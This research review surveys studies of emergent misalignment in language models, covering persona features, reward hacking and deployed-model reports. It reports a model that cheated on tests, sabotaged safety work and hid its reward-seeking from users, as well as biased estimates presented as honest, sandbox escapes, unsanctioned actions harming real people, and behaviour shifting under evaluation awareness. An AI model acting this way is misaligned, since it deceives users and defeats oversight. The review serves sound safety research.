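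The test with several subjects gave mixed results. Nadaf trained a model on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects, then compared it with a model made by adding together the weight changes from four separately trained models. Joint training made misaligned answers more probable than adding the weight changes did, as the inference account predicts. When Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of good answers, adding the weight changes had the larger effect. The jointly trained model's answers were not reliably more misaligned than those of a model trained on a single subject.

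The removal and injection experiments are therefore more convincing than the case against accumulation. A shared persona subspace could itself be where side effects accumulate. All the results come from one model and one fine-tuning method, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Nadaf extracted the subspace after the model had been trained to be an assistant, so it isn't clear whether pretraining or the assistant training created it.

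### Persona features and the data that activate them

OpenAI's researchers had found similar structures in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions, called features, respond to recognizable concepts. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They tested 1,000 of the 2.1 million features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs.

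The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, though the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions at that level. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice.

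The models adopted different personas depending on their training data. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and satire, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

Li and colleagues, who found that misbehaviour fades with distance from the fine-tuning data, also reject the idea of a general evil persona. When they rewrote advice as code without changing its content, misalignment fell sharply, and across their experiments on format it fell by an average of 52.5%. When they took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed from it the misalignment direction of a model trained on insecure code, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Removing the medical model's own misalignment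 direction lowered the rate to 1.30%.

They also compared fine-tuned models with models that had been told to act evil. Misbehaviour fell with distance in the fine-tuned models but showed no overall trend in the instructed ones, where correlations varied widely, from -0.66 to 0.69. These results are good evidence against one persona that takes over everywhere. They are compatible with several personas that depend on context, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own experiments. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) likewise finds partial overlap, with three of the five most important attention-head locations recurring in every fine-tuned model it examined.

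*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) examines what kind of text these features come from. In four open models, harmful fine-tuning made features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation more active. Steering with a single feature made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Among a million web documents, those that most activated the harmful features included many stories about villains, domination and abuse.

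Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to invented questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. When another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, fine-tuning on them produced a rate as high as 10.42%, with much less incoherence. New questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of 3.96% in the same setting. The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but so did the format or the style of machine-written text.

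Vetter and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had induced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports doing so with chemistry answers from Stack Exchange. One dataset contained the most upvoted answers, and the other contained the most downvoted answers to the same questions. Both made the models broadly misaligned, and the downvoted answers had the larger effect.

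The difference in format may explain the conflict, since the chemistry answers were replies to real questions and the web documents were not. The effect of the upvoted answers is harder to explain by inference about a bad author. It better fits either the accumulation account or the view that further training partly erases earlier safety training. The extra effect of the downvoted answers could still come from such inference.

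### Varying the learning schedule

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a different training path would lead to a better-behaved solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size during training. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, while others repeatedly raised and lowered it, which can move the weights from one solution to another.

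In general, the better a model had learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved on unrelated questions. The researchers looked for exceptions, pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also behaved better. With 200 or more test questions, the largest difference in behavior within such a pair was under 5 points on a 100-point scale. It was 16 to 17 points on the original 24 questions, but they attribute that to the small sample.

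Changing the path made little difference, but this is only weak evidence against the implicit-regularization account. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data, and Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may have ended in the same minimum. The test also covered only one model and one dataset. Ordinary training can also miss a better-behaved solution that exists, like the narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

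The researchers found clearer evidence that the starting point matters. They recorded a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well the model would behave on that question afterward. The activations explained between 20% and 50% of the variance in the later scores. Activations from the pretrained model and from the version trained to follow instructions both predicted the scores.

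This shows that the spread of misbehaviour is partly predictable in advance, which agrees with Li and colleagues' distance measurements. It does not show that a persona is responsible, because some questions are easier to answer harmfully than others, and activations would contain that information whatever caused the misalignment. The fine-tuning data may also account for much of the unexplained variance.

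### Good values from narrow training

If a few bad examples can activate a harmful persona, a few good ones should be able to activate a helpful one. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. About as many examples of good advice on a different subject, health, reduced the misalignment to 0.5%. But restoring an earlier persona may be easier than creating a new one. Dubiński and colleagues also still found traces of misalignment after 10,000 harmless examples when the test contained a cue.

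In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that had no earlier safety training to restore. Before fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model wrote the safe answers by following one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties), virtue-ethical, or subordinate to human authority.

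Every version became much safer on a broad set of harmful requests, including kinds that the researchers had filtered out of its training data. Even the least successful version gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. The models might just have learned to refuse more often, so the researchers also asked them whether they agreed with various moral statements. The consequentialist models tended to agree with utilitarian statements, and the deontological ones with statements about duty. The subordinate models' answers matched their principles less clearly.

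Given the moral statements, a simple habit of refusing is an unlikely explanation, but each model could still have picked up the vocabulary of its moral theory from the revised answers. The ranking of the four sets of principles also changed with the breadth of training. The virtue-ethical model was safest after training on many kinds of harmful request, while the consequentialist model was safest after training on harassment alone. How well values generalize therefore depends on which values they are, perhaps because pretrained models represent some moral outlooks more coherently than others.

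These experiments suggest that generalization from narrow training is not inherently biased toward bad behaviour. Training on 500 narrow examples improved behaviour on requests that the training never covered, which is relevant to the dispute over whether values generalize as well as skills. But the test requests were recognizably harmful, and the model only had to answer them safely. The experiments did not include long tasks in which a harmful action would earn more reward.

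### What order and optimizer could still reveal

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the explanations based on personas, implied intent and the training process are contested, and that nobody has been able to test them against one another. The same is largely true of the simplicity-bias and implicit-regularization accounts. Both predict that a broad persona will spread if it takes few bits to specify and needs only a small change in the weights. Here too, the clearest test would change only the data order or the optimizer.

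Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues allow a rough comparison of training orders. When they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless chat and insecure code, with 20% to 90% insecure code, 22% to 25% of its answers to questions with the coding cue were misaligned. When they trained it on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless chats, the rate was 0.41%, even though about 38% of all the training examples were insecure code. A Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in either order, so the large difference favours an account in which the training path affects what the model learns.

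The researchers did not design this as a test of training order, and they did not match the amounts of data. The later training removed most of what the earlier training had taught, whereas in the maze experiments preferences from the first stage often persisted. One reason may be that the second stage returned the model to behaviour it had learned long before.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that whether emergent misalignment appears at all depends on the fine-tuning method and on how much of the model it can change. In one experiment, steering a model away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, apparently because training compensated for the steering. These results show that the training procedure affects the outcome, but they are less useful for choosing between the accounts, because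 a method that limits which weights can change also changes the prior.

A different prior does not always help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the pretraining data to make models better behaved from the start, but all four of its models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. A Bayesian learner could also become misaligned despite a better prior. In the earlier calculation, if the prior made the careful author another 1,000 times as probable, only ten more bad examples would cancel the change.

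Most of these studies measure short answers graded by another language model, and Li and colleagues' grader agreed only moderately with people, with a correlation of about 0.6. An answer that praises a dictator is clearly bad, but it does not show that the model would competently pursue any goal if it could act. A persona might have stable aims, or it might only make the model talk like a villain. To find out, researchers would need to give fine-tuned models long tasks in which the persona's apparent goals and the user's goals call for different actions, and check whether the models' choices consistently favour the same outcome.

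## Reports on deployed models

Developers and outside evaluators test leading language models on long tasks where a forbidden shortcut can conflict with what the user wants. These models have gone through the full training that developers use for their products, which no controlled experiment reproduces. But developers disclose little about that training. Anthropic publishes a system card describing its models' tests and risks, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the training summary in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and those in earlier cards. Reports on such models can therefore show the results of production training, but they seldom explain what caused them.

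### Hard proofs and easy pictures

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. But leading models still make mistakes that a child would not make.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates add up under this standard, so a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each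 answer right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time.

All five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they seem to have had the necessary skills but used them unreliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

These scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and kept only questions where a failure would seem absurd. *Humanity's First Exam* is still good evidence that a model can score high on single tries and yet be inconsistent.

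*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger gap between models and people on tasks that require scanning an image, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. The sets of problems the models solved overlapped only weakly, so one model's failures are of little use for predicting another's.

Skills are uneven within software and research too. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 could solve some programming tasks that no public model it had previously tested had solved. On an open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR (2026) also judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited the comparison to tasks with verifiable results.

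These findings weaken the simple claim that skills generalize and goals do not. Soares's argument concerns reasoning and planning, so poor vision in models need not refute it. But a comparison of skills with values has to apply the same standard to both. Counting one success as proof that a skill generalizes, and one lapse as proof that a value does not, favors skills regardless of how the models behave. If one lapse is enough to show failure, even elementary skills often fail to generalize. A fair test would make one change to the situation and measure, over many runs, how often the model can still do the task and how often it still respects the user's wishes.

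Inconsistent skills also make learned goals harder to identify. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misread a screenshot may still have exactly the goal the user intended. A bad action is weak evidence of a wrong goal unless it recurs across repeated runs and similar situations.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how training measures success, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, describes an Anthropic study of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks in a realistic setting. The model then misbehaved more broadly. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that it wanted as much reward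 as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

This result is stronger than a short answer praising a dictator, because the model acted against its users in a practical task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates the spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment, using a simple open-source training environment and four or five runs per setting. Inoculation prompting, which also had some success in the fine-tuning experiments, reduced misalignment, as did training in environments that are harder to exploit.

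As another countermeasure, the researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents meant to implant a belief that would stop the spread. Behavioural tests suggested that the models had acquired the belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. The same method did change how models generalized when it taught them a new association instead of trying to override an old one. A model's existing associations with cheating therefore seem to strongly affect how it generalizes. Both the simplicity-bias and implicit-regularization accounts can explain this.

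The reward favoured the cheating, so it is not goal misgeneralization. The later sabotage is closer to goal misgeneralization, because learning to cheat at coding did not require sabotage. Evans currently guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in language models works through personas, as in emergent misalignment, but that reward hacking may reflect a drive for reward that the assistant persona has not fully absorbed.

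### Values that bias answers

Evans's group has also found a subtler problem in commercial models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user requested the most accurate figure but mentioned a bet with a friend, under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that sent the donation to the good cause half the time.

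The bias score is 2(p - 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that favoured the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, so 58% of its estimates did.

Claude models often revised an estimate until it crossed the threshold that favored the good cause, while their written reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. In one run, the good cause required a figure below 40 million, and Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots and settled on 36 million. Qwen models more often acknowledged that they were aiming for the result that favored the good cause.

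More realistic questions gave similar results. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such preference for their developer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. When a user asked for a random choice between two leisure activities, several models also favoured activities they had rated highly.

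Betley and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning may not remove this bias. Nobody knows the right number of giraffe spots, and any single estimate could be honest, so a grader who sees one answer has nothing to penalize. The grader could detect the bias only by comparing many answers to different versions of the question. "Estimate accurately" and "estimate accurately, but lean toward the good cause" can therefore earn the same reward, like the battery and the corner in the maze.

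It is less clear that the bias comes from the models' own values. A user who mentions a good cause may seem to want the donation, so the model could be trying to please the user. To test this, the researchers changed the bet so that the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. Trying to please the user probably explains part of the bias, but it explains the answers to the questions about AI companies less well.

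The scores are also a poor basis for ranking models. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, and a model with weaker preferences would show less bias even if it were no better at keeping them out of its answers.

### The fall in unauthorized access

Evans points out that if a billion people use a model, a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour affects many of them. Developers increasingly report such rates. Anthropic reports that some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and served the user's task rather than any independent goal. This looks more like pursuing a proxy goal, such as finishing the task whatever the rules, than like scheming. However, the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, so newer versions don't improve in every respect.

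*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests, although it was better at finding security flaws. Sandboxes are isolated computing environments meant to limit what a model can reach.

The tendency to escape therefore does not have to grow with a model's skill. But the result does not show what reduced that tendency. Developers can change the data, the rewards, the order of training and the optimizer between versions, and each of the four accounts could explain an improvement that followed some change of this kind.

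The result also does not show that escapes by earlier models came from goal misgeneralization. If training rewarded a model for finishing tasks and never checked how it obtained its credentials, taking them from outside the sandbox would have earned full reward, and the reward would be at fault. If training had instead penalized such actions whenever they were detected, the same behaviour in a new environment would be evidence of misgeneralization. It is similarly unclear whether the preference for Anthropic is misgeneralization. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude covers how the model should relate to the company, so some loyalty may be intended, even if biased forecasts are not.

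### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave better in tests because it recognizes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

At that rate, only 40 of 1,000 test runs would be free of the suspicion. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, it could still misbehave up to 7% of the time when it suspected nothing, at 95% confidence. Those 40 runs might also differ from ordinary use in other ways.

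A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activations to get closer to measuring whether the thought affected what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how much those choices changed, or in which direction. This is a fair criticism, since a model might take more care in a test, or less if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

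The second possibility is a practical concern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

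Newer models behaved better, but *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. It is also unclear which of the two explains the drop in sandbox escapes.

When Betley and colleagues added a note saying that the giraffe question and similar ones were part of an evaluation, value leakage fell on average, so tests that models recognize may understate the bias. Without the note, Claude Opus 4.8 raised the possibility of a test in only about 5% of its full reasoning transcripts. Awareness of being tested therefore probably does not explain the original bias.

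### Disclosures that would separate the accounts

The most basic information missing from these reports is which actions training rewarded. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a model misgeneralized or learned a goal that the reward favoured. Three other disclosures would help distinguish between the accounts.

**Random seeds.** Retraining a leading model from scratch many times would cost too much, but a developer could repeat a late stage of training with different seeds, starting each run from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). *Shallow Beliefs* already reports each of its runs separately. If unauthorized access varied widely between runs, the results in a system card would describe one model rather than the training recipe. Variation concentrated in situations far from the training data would support the manifold account.

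**Training order.** A developer could test the implicit-regularization account by training two copies of a model on the same data and rewards, but with two stages swapped. A lasting difference in what the copies pursued would favour the account. Publishing only the order of the training stages would be less informative, but it would let outsiders check whether a model's odd preferences match what it learned first.

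Testing checkpoints saved during training could show when a tendency appeared. If reward hacking and unrelated misbehaviour rose together, and disabling one internal structure reduced both, this would support the compositionality account. If the model moved from a crude rule to a more accurate one as it trained on more data, this would fit singular learning theory's version of the simplicity-bias account. Checkpoints could also help with the dispute about awareness by showing whether unauthorized access fell before the model began to suspect that it was being tested.
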